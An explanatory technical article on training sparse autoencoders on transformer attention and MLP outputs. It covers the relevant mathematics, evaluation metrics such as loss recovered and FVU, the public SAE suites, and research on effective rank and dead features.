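# Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and MLP outputs

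## What do attention layers and MLP layers do, and what does a sparse autoencoder add?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a repeated phrase, which the raw numbers rarely do. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between words, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) transforms the information at each word. Researchers train separate SAEs on the outputs of the two parts and use the resulting lists of directions to work out what each part contributed.

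### One layer as two additions

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The length of that vector runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each part of each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total at a token position the residual stream. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer, then the layer does the following, in the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

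$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

$$x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

To compute the output at position $i$, attention uses the vectors at every position up to $i$, while the MLP uses only the vector at position $i$. Any information about earlier text in a token's vector must therefore have come through attention, in this layer or a lower one. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the next-token prediction.

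An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that is still a common test subject, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The head then takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to $i$. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the weights make up the attention pattern ($d_h$ is the length of the query vector):

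$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

With these weights the head averages the value vectors. The result is the head output $z$, which the output matrix $W_O$ maps back to the width of the residual stream. The attention output is the sum over heads:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i) = \sum_{\text{heads } h} W_O^{h} z_i^{h}$$

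Most implementations join the $z$ vectors of all heads end to end and multiply once by a large $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this equals multiplying each head's $z$ by its own slice of $W_O$ and summing the results, so each head makes its own addition to the residual stream. They also paired each head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends, and its $W_V$ and $W_O$ as the OV circuit, which sets what the head copies from an attended position and writes to the current one.

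The MLP has a simpler formula:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Here $g$ acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the MLP output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this can be read as a lookup, in which a neuron that detects its pattern in the stream adds its stored vector.

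The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part of the layer uses it. The rescaling factor depends on the input, but if an analyst holds it constant for a given text, the step becomes linear and can be combined with the next matrix.

### Why attention divides cleanly and an MLP does not

Suppose two earlier components wrote the vectors $a$ and $b$, so the stream at some position is $a + b$. When the attention pattern is fixed, a head only multiplies by constants and adds. The value vector is $W_V a + W_V b$, and the attention weighting and the output matrix act on each term separately. The head's output therefore splits exactly into a part due to $a$ and a part due to $b$, and likewise into a part from each source token.

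Elhage and colleagues used a thought experiment to justify treating attention patterns as fixed. They imagined running the model on a text, recording all the attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns imposed. In the second run, each head is a linear function of the residual stream. Holding the patterns fixed shows what a head moved but not why it attended there, because it leaves out how the pattern depends on the stream. That dependence runs through a product of queries and keys and then a softmax, neither of which is linear.

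An MLP's output can't be split this way, even for a single neuron. Suppose $a$ alone gives a ReLU neuron an input of 3, and $b$ alone gives it an input of −2. Separately, they would produce activations of 3 and 0. Together, they give an input of 1 and an activation of 1. That activation can't be divided exactly into a share for $a$ and a share for $b$, because the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that traces a feature from one attention layer back to earlier attention layers, but stops at MLPs because of this limit.

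There are approximate ways to trace computation through an MLP despite its nonlinearity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study Llama 3.1 8B, whose activation function multiplies each input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For attribution, they freeze that factor at its value on the text being studied. This makes the MLP linear enough to trace, but the resulting account is an approximation that holds for that text. Other researchers replace the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from its input.

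### Units with several unrelated roles

Each neuron and each head makes its own addition, but many are hard to interpret because they do several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer transformer that became active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic, but they judged each head by the ten SAE features most closely tied to it, so the estimate depends on the method that it helps to motivate.

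A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can have only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can give each feature one of these. The features then interfere with each other, because an active feature looks like slight activity in many others. If most features are absent most of the time, few are active at the same time, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can filter out the small false signals.

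In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in networks small enough to check. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored additional ones at other angles. The experiment proves that training can produce superposition, but the paper is cautious about how much of it a real language model contains.

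A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a calculation for one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to predict text therefore favors the neuron with two meanings.

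Researchers disagree about how poorly neurons serve as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to nearly match the whole model's behavior, making the set roughly as compact as one made of SAE features. They argue that neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons because researchers had used the coordinates of the MLP output, which need circuits about a hundred times larger. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to treat neurons as individual units, but no such step acts on the separate coordinates of the output vector. Interpreting an MLP output or an attention output as it enters the residual stream therefore still requires a way to find meaningful directions. Also, finding a compact set of neurons for one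 grammatical task does not show that each neuron in it is interpretable.

### What the autoencoder does

An SAE looks for those directions without labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a vector $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

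The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Writing $d_m$ for column $m$ and $\varepsilon$ for whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, one gets an identity that holds for every input:

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_m f_m\, d_m + \varepsilon$$

A feature is one such direction together with its activation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer the word "latent" for the learned direction, to distinguish it from the concepts the model is thought to use. The distinction matters whichever word is used, because the training procedure guarantees only that the directions rebuild the vector well, and they may not match those concepts.

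The dictionary has many more entries than the vector has numbers. Bricken and colleagues, for example, concentrated on a dictionary that describes 512 neuron activations by 4,096 features. With 4,096 unknowns and 512 equations there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector, and what narrows the choice is the demand that nearly all activations be zero. Researchers have imposed it in several ways. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU for $\sigma$ and added to the squared reconstruction error a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty:

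$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m$$

Such a penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) avoids this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Gemma Scope 2 mostly uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero when it is below that feature's learned threshold, together with a penalty on the number of active features.

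The encoder is deliberately simple. Stronger algorithms exist for the same problem, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover structure the model itself cannot access. An encoder that resembles an MLP layer should be about as powerful as the layers it helps to explain.

### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. A low L0 makes the description short, and a good SAE also has a small reconstruction error. Low values of both don't guarantee that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector with a single active feature, but would be of no interest because it would just list all possible vectors.

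Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the reconstruction takes the place of the original vector. With $L$ for the model's prediction loss,

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where "deleted" means that zeros replace the vector. If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 5.0 after deletion and stands at 3.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 80 per cent. The score depends heavily on how much harm deletion does. Had deletion raised the loss to 13.0, the same reconstruction damage of 0.4 would have scored 96 per cent. Gao and colleagues made this objection to scores for the residual stream, whose deletion wrecks the model. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2 per cent on GPT-4 by this measure, yet with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted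 text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

Dead features are dictionary entries that never activate on a large sample of text, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. In their tests, up to 90 per cent of features died without countermeasures. Better initial weights and an extra training term that trains dead features to predict the reconstruction error reduced this to 7 per cent in the 16-million-feature SAE.

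Ablation removes or replaces a component's output to see what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which can push the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. To ablate a single feature, researchers subtract $f_m d_m$ from the vector and run the rest of the model as usual. Ablating features is a useful check because an SAE trains only on activations and could pick up patterns in the text that don't affect the model's predictions. When Bricken and colleagues ablated a feature for Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, which suggests that the feature affects the model's behaviour as well as reflecting patterns in the data.

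### Why train on one layer's output?

Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream, which contains everything available to later layers. But the stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers, which makes it hard to tell which layer added a feature. The stream leaving layer 10, for example, is the sum of 21 vectors: the token's embedding, ten attention outputs and ten MLP outputs. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that most residual-stream features remain relatively unchanged from layer to layer, so layer 3 may have added a feature that an SAE finds at layer 10.

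A made-up stream shows what gets lost. Its three dimensions stand for "the text is in French", "a name came earlier" and "a verb comes next".

| | French | Name earlier | Verb next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering layer 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention output | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stream between the two parts | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| MLP output | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stream leaving layer 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An SAE on the stream that leaves the layer would have three active features, each at 3. The result would be the same if the stream had entered at (3, 3, 3) and layer 10 had added nothing. An SAE on the attention output would have one active feature, the earlier name, at 3. An SAE on the MLP output would have "a verb comes next" active at 2 and, because feature activations cannot be negative, a separate feature active at 1 that points away from French. The final sum does not show that the MLP partly erased French.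 Such erasure may well occur in practice, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints in 2021 that some neurons and heads clear out what earlier layers wrote.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of the same layer, and found that the features they captured varied with the component. An SAE for attention can be trained on either the finished output or the concatenated $z$ vectors before $W_O$ is applied.

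Suppose the name in the example came from an earlier token, where an MLP in layer 6 detected it and wrote a 4 along the name direction. A head in layer 10 then placed a weight of 0.75 on that token and copied the direction unchanged, which gives the 3 in the table. So attention wrote the name feature at this position, but an earlier MLP detected the name. The layer 10 MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it, so its 2 for "a verb comes next" may depend on the copied name feature. The two outputs are separate vectors, but the computations behind them depend on each other, so separating the outputs may not fully separate the mechanisms.

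## Which vectors are the autoencoders trained on, and how well do they reconstruct them?

Attention and the MLP each end with a matrix multiplication, and researchers can train an SAE on either the input or the output of that multiplication. In attention, it turns the joined head outputs $z$ into the attention output, and in the MLP, it turns the neuron activations into the MLP output. The choice of site can affect which features the SAE finds and makes scores harder to compare.

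### Before or after the last matrix

Kissane and colleagues trained on the joined $z$ vectors, mainly because each stretch of such a vector belongs to one head, so features can be traced to heads. They trained one SAE per layer instead of one per head so that a feature spread over several heads could still appear as a single dictionary entry. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used the same site in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. So did *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) instead used the attention output after $W_O$ in Llama 3.1 8B.

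The names of published SAEs don't always show this difference. Kissane and colleagues call theirs "Attention Output SAEs", although they reconstruct $z$. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues publish the attention SAEs in a folder named "attn_out", and the model card describes them as trained on the attention output. According to their technical paper, these SAEs reconstruct the joined head outputs before $W_O$ and before the normalisation step that follows $W_O$ in Gemma models. To find what one of these features adds to the residual stream, one therefore has to multiply its direction by $W_O$ and then account for the normalisation.

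Gemma models also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and both Gemma suites take the MLP output after that step. Their MLP SAEs therefore reconstruct the vector that the MLP adds to the stream, while their attention SAEs reconstruct a vector from two steps before the one that attention adds.

Early work on MLPs trained SAEs on neuron activations. Bricken and colleagues did this in a one-layer transformer, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues did the same in another one-layer model so that they could compare results directly. The larger suites use the MLP output instead. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so $W_{\text{out}}$ must map at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space to zero, and changes along those dimensions don't affect the MLP output. An SAE trained on neuron activations still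 has to reconstruct that part of the vector, because squared error counts it like any other. Training on the MLP output avoids this, but training on neuron activations has the advantage of showing which neurons make up each feature.

### Does $W_O$ change which features appear?

Kissane and colleagues expected SAEs to find the same features on either side of $W_O$, because the attention output is a linear function of $z$. The algebra partly supports them. If an SAE writes $z$ as a sum of features plus an error, multiplying by $W_O$ gives

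$$W_O z = W_O b + \sum_m f_m\, (W_O d_m) + W_O\, \varepsilon$$

Every dictionary for $z$ therefore converts into a dictionary for the attention output, with the same features active by the same amounts. But the two dictionaries may not score equally well in training, because an SAE on $z$ is trained to make $\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$ small, while an SAE on the attention output is trained to make $\lVert W_O\, \varepsilon \rVert^2$ small. These two quantities always put errors in the same order only if $W_O$ stretches every direction by the same factor.

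Suppose two directions, A and B, each carry one feature, and $W_O$ triples the length of vectors along A and halves the length of those along B. On some token, $z$ has a component of 2 along A and 3 along B.

| | Along A | Along B | Squared error without A | Squared error without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined head outputs $z$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Attention output | 6 | 1.5 | 36 | 2.25 |

If only one feature may be active, the best choice for $z$ is B and the best choice for the attention output is A, so the two SAEs would describe the same token with different features. With a limit of two active features they would agree, so in practice the choice of site should matter most for features that only just fall within the limit. For the same reason, a direction that $W_O$ shrinks nearly to zero may get a dictionary entry in an SAE on $z$ but not in one on the attention output.

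When an SAE is trained after $W_O$, squared error weighs a feature by the size of what the layer writes to the residual stream, which is closer to what later layers receive. Size is only a rough guide to importance, though, because later layers may amplify a small direction or ignore a large one. An SAE trained before $W_O$ preserves the boundaries between heads, but it must also reconstruct some variation that hardly reaches the stream.

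### The released suites

Most researchers don't train SAEs for every layer themselves, because the cost is high. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Three public suites cover both parts of every layer:

| Suite | Models with full coverage | Dictionary sizes for attention and MLP | Attention site |
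|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | Joined $z$ |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K and 128K | Attention output |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | 16K and 256K | Joined $z$ |

Each suite also covers the residual stream after every layer. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. However, it covers only the residual stream at three layers for the largest Gemma 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries. Each of the 32 layers has SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, plus transcoders, and each of these four kinds comes in two sizes.

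McDougall and colleagues extended full coverage to a 27-billion-parameter model and released matching SAEs for the instruction-tuned version of each Gemma 3 model. Every layer has SAEs with target L0s of about 10 and about 100. Four layers per model, roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through, have a wider choice of sizes and sparsity levels. Only the residual stream has dictionaries with a million entries; the largest for attention and MLP outputs have 256K.

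### How well the 2024 attention SAEs did

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE for each attention layer of GPT-2 Small, one for a layer of Gemma-2B, and one for a layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer research model. To judge interpretability, they randomly selected 30 live features from each layer and looked at the texts on which each feature was active. The table orders the layers of GPT-2 Small by the share of these features they judged interpretable.

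| Model and layer | Judged interpretable | Loss recovered | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 2 | 97% | 90% | 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 97% | 88% | 15 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 87% | 78% | 20 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 80% | 85% | 20 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 80% | 85% | 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 77% | 84% | 15 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 77% | 83% | 21 |
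| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 77% | 82% | 19 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 70% | 83% | 19 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 63% | 89% | 8 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 60% | 76% | 20 |
| GELU-2L, layer 1 | 83% | 87% | 12 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 66% | 75% | 90 |

With only 30 features sampled per layer, an observed share of 80 per cent (24 of 30) has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 90 per cent. The interval is about 42 to 75 per cent for layer 8 and about 83 to 99 per cent for layer 2. The table therefore supports the claim that layer 8 has fewer interpretable features than layer 2, but not a ranking of the many layers between 70 and 87 per cent. The average of 80 per cent over all of GPT-2 Small is more precise because it covers 360 features. The researchers judged interpretability themselves and warn that human judgment may be flawed. They also excluded dead features, so the percentages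 don't measure how much of each dictionary is in use.

The Gemma-2B SAE performs worse on every measure. It uses 90 active features per token, four times as many as most of the GPT-2 SAEs, but recovers only 75 per cent of the loss. One layer of one larger model can't establish a trend, but this result is a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 figures hold for larger models.

### Why loss recovered cannot rank the sites

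Layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has the best score in the table, 99 per cent with three active features. But the score depends on how much harm deleting the layer's output does, as well as on the reconstruction, so the high score may show only that deleting this output does unusual harm. Scores are even harder to compare between different sites. In the following made-up example, the model's normal loss is 3.00.

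| Site | Loss after deletion | Loss with the SAE | Damage done by the SAE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 3.05 | 3.02 | 0.02 | 60% |
| MLP output | 3.20 | 3.02 | 0.02 | 90% |
| Residual stream | 11.00 | 3.08 | 0.08 | 99% |

The attention and MLP SAEs harm the model's performance equally, but the attention SAE scores 60 per cent and the MLP SAE scores 90 per cent. The residual-stream SAE does four times as much harm and has the highest score. The scores differ this way because they compare the harm each SAE does with the harm from deleting the vector it reconstructs. An attention output is only one of many additions to the stream, and later layers can often do without it, whereas deleting the stream itself ruins the model's performance.

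Using zeros as the baseline also distorts the recovery score if the vector has a large constant part. Suppose that replacing an MLP output with zeros raises the loss by 0.50, but replacing it with its average raises the loss by only 0.10. An SAE whose reconstruction raises the loss by 0.02 then recovers 96 per cent of the loss measured against zeros and 80 per cent measured against the average. The scores differ because zeros also remove the constant part, which the decoder's bias can supply without any active features.

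An alternative is to report what Lieberum and colleagues call delta loss, which is the loss with the SAE in place minus the normal loss. Delta loss doesn't depend on the loss after deletion, but a low value may mean only that the layer matters little on average text. In the table, an attention SAE that always returned zeros would add only 0.05 to the loss, less than the residual-stream SAE adds. To interpret either metric, a reader needs the normal loss, the loss after deletion and the loss with the SAE.

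A measure of the reconstruction itself helps too. Lieberum and colleagues use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average vector $\mu$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the average. He and colleagues report a similar-looking quantity, explained variance, but define it without subtracting the average:

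$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

If the average vector has a squared length of 9 and the variation around it has a mean squared length of 1, an autoencoder that always outputs the average gets an FVU of 1, meaning it explains none of the variation, but an explained variance of about 90 per cent. The two suites' figures are therefore not interchangeable at any site whose vectors have a large average.

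### What comparisons across sites found

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on all three sites, in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B. They aimed to compare two SAE designs at each site, not to rank the sites. The older design uses an L1 penalty, which shrinks the activations of active features. For example, if a single feature should have an activation of 1 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1, the SAE minimises $(1 - f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the feature's activation in the SAE. The minimum is at $f = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the activation is half its true value even though the SAE could reconstruct the vector perfectly.

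Their gated SAE uses one set of encoder outputs to determine which features are active and another to set their sizes, and it applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. At every site they tested, it achieved better fidelity for a given L0, and in typical settings it needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. A small blind study was inconclusive about which design had the more interpretable features. Because a change of design can halve the number of active features at a single site, a difference in L0 between an attention SAE from one project and an MLP SAE from another may not reflect any difference between attention and MLPs.

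Lieberum and colleagues compared the sites on Gemma 2 using one SAE design. Delta loss was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for attention or MLP SAEs, while FVU was roughly the same for all three. The SAEs therefore rebuilt similar shares of each vector, but errors in the residual stream hurt prediction more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because the output of one attention or MLP layer is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in that output is a small relative error in what later layers read. McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemma 3, although the plot they cite is labelled as showing only residual-stream SAEs.

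In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50 on the attention output of a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The normalised squared error was 0.33, meaning that the reconstruction missed about a third of the vector's squared variation, yet substituting the reconstruction for the original raised the model's average loss by only about 0.008. The missing third still matters for explaining the layer, since it could contain something that the model needs on rare but important texts.

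Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error of attention SAEs rises over about the first 100 tokens and is essentially flat after that. The error of MLP SAEs peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly. They speculate that attention layers do more once there is earlier text to draw on, while much of what an MLP does is local, such as detecting short word sequences. A test on short prompts would therefore make an attention SAE look more accurate than a test on long documents would.

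### Attention outputs use fewer directions

The attention output and the MLP output of a layer have the same number of dimensions, but Wang and colleagues found that they fill the space differently. They collected 10 million vectors per site, subtracted the average and computed the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how far the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from the most spread to the least. From these they calculated the effective rank:

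$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank ranges from 1, when the vectors lie on a single line, to the number of dimensions, when they spread equally in all directions. In four dimensions, singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of about 2.6, or 64 per cent of the maximum. A value of 64 per cent therefore means that the spread is uneven, but the vectors can still occupy every dimension.

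Across the models that Wang and colleagues studied, attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and MLP outputs around 90 per cent. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the attention output had an effective rank of 2,523 out of 4,096. They give further results for the middle layers of other models:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
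|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, general English | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia 160M, general English | 434 | 594 | 662 |
| Pythia 2.8B, general English | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3 4B, general English | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3 8B, code | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

The MLP output's effective rank exceeds the attention output's by a third to a half in every row. Wang and colleagues summarise the residual stream's effective rank as also near 90 per cent, but it is lower than the attention output's for Qwen3 4B, and for Qwen3 8B on code. The results therefore support the contrast between attention and MLPs better than the claim that attention has the lowest effective rank.

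They also tested how many directions are needed at each site by replacing its vectors with versions that kept only the directions in which they varied most. They then measured the loss recovered, again relative to replacing the vectors with zeros. In Llama's middle layer, keeping 39.1 per cent of the dimensions was enough to recover over 99 per cent of the loss for the attention output, compared with 95.3 per cent for the MLP output and 96.9 per cent for the residual stream. The weakness of loss recovered as a metric probably understates the gap between the attention output and the residual stream. Deleting one attention output usually raises the loss far less than deleting the stream, so 99 per cent recovery is a stricter requirement for the attention output because it allows a smaller remaining increase in loss.

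Part of the cause is $W_O$. Wang and colleagues took a direction $e$ in the attention output and split the variance along it into two factors:

$$\text{Var}(e \cdot W_O z) = \lVert v \rVert^2 \;\text{Var}(\hat{v} \cdot z), \qquad v = W_O^{\top} e, \quad \hat{v} = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

The factor $\lVert v \rVert^2$ measures how much $W_O$ stretches or shrinks whatever it sends along $e$, and the other factor measures how much the joined head outputs vary before $W_O$ acts on them. The comparison showed that $W_O$ compresses $z$ into fewer directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the heads write to overlapping dimensions, which they expect from attention superposition, the hypothesis that heads jointly produce features. Each of Llama's 32 heads can write to at most 128 dimensions, so the heads could fill the stream's 4,096 dimensions only if no two overlapped.

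In the models that Wang and colleagues examined, $W_O$ stretches some directions much more than others, so the condition under which the two training goals agree does not hold. This removes a reason to expect SAEs on either side of $W_O$ to find the same features. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer, one on each side of the matrix, could show how many features differ.

### Dead features in attention dictionaries

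When He and colleagues released Llama Scope, they wrote that dead features were "rarely an issue" and used no extra training term to revive them. Several of the same researchers later examined those SAEs with Wang and found many dead features at the attention site. Vectors with a low effective rank had more dead features, and these were the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. To check that the pattern did not depend on one set of training choices, Wang and colleagues trained new SAEs with other dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity. With 32,768 features, they obtained:

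| Vector in Llama 3.1 8B | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

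Losing this many features can defeat the purpose of an SAE. When 90.3 per cent of 32,768 features are dead, about 3,200 remain, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the vector they describe. Counting the active features in two dictionaries of equal size also can't show whether attention or MLP features are more varied, because a lower count for attention may reflect failed training.

Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting point. An SAE normally begins with random feature directions. Wang and colleagues instead take the directions of greatest spread, 768 of them in most experiments, and project every random feature onto the space they span. With $V$ for the matrix whose columns are those directions, each feature starts as

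$$d_m \leftarrow V V^{\top} d_m$$

and the encoder starts with the same directions as the decoder. In Llama's middle layer, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, the average number of dead features fell from 16,144 to 4. The training term that Gao and colleagues had introduced to revive dead features left 55. The normalised error was 0.334 with ordinary training, 0.322 with the extra term and 0.317 with the new starting point. The improvement in reconstruction is thus real but modest, given how many features came back to life.

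With a million features, many still died when only the starting point was changed. More died than with the extra training term, although the reconstruction was better. Wang and colleagues then changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, from the usual Adam to a variant called SparseAdam. Adam keeps a running record of past gradients for each weight. If a feature has been inactive for a long time, its record is out of date, and the update can be far too large when the feature next activates. SparseAdam changes the record and the weights only when the feature is active. Together, the new starting point and SparseAdam reduced dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent.

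Revived features are not necessarily useful or interpretable. In layer 7 of Llama, the SAE with the new starting point had 5,308 dead features and the one with the extra training term had only 98, yet the first reconstructed the vectors better. Some revived features evidently contribute little. Wang and colleagues also rated 50 features from an ordinary SAE and 50 from one with the new starting point, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern, with at most two exceptions, in 30 of the ordinary features and 31 of the others.

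The method brings little or no benefit when training begins with many active features and gradually reduces the number, because the features tend to drift out of the chosen directions early on. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, was trained on such a schedule. For these cases, Wang and colleagues recommend first training the SAE on a lower-dimensional version of the data, then returning to the full space once the SAE is sparse.

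### Two explanations for dead features

Wang and colleagues call low effective rank a key cause of dead features in their summary, but in their discussion they describe only a strong correlation. They say there that the causal mechanism is unresolved and could involve optimisation dynamics or competition between features. Dead features could plausibly arise because features start in random directions, which point partly to where attention outputs hardly vary. Once training has turned some features towards the directions that do vary, those features respond more strongly than the rest and fill the top $k$. A feature outside the top $k$ gets no gradient, so it may stay dead.

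They also projected the initial features onto a random subspace of the same size as a control. This made training worse, so the choice of directions matters, not just their number. But their table suggests that effective rank alone doesn't determine how many features die. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), yet at an L0 of 32, 45.7 per cent of features are dead at layer 15 and only 0.3 per cent at layer 23.

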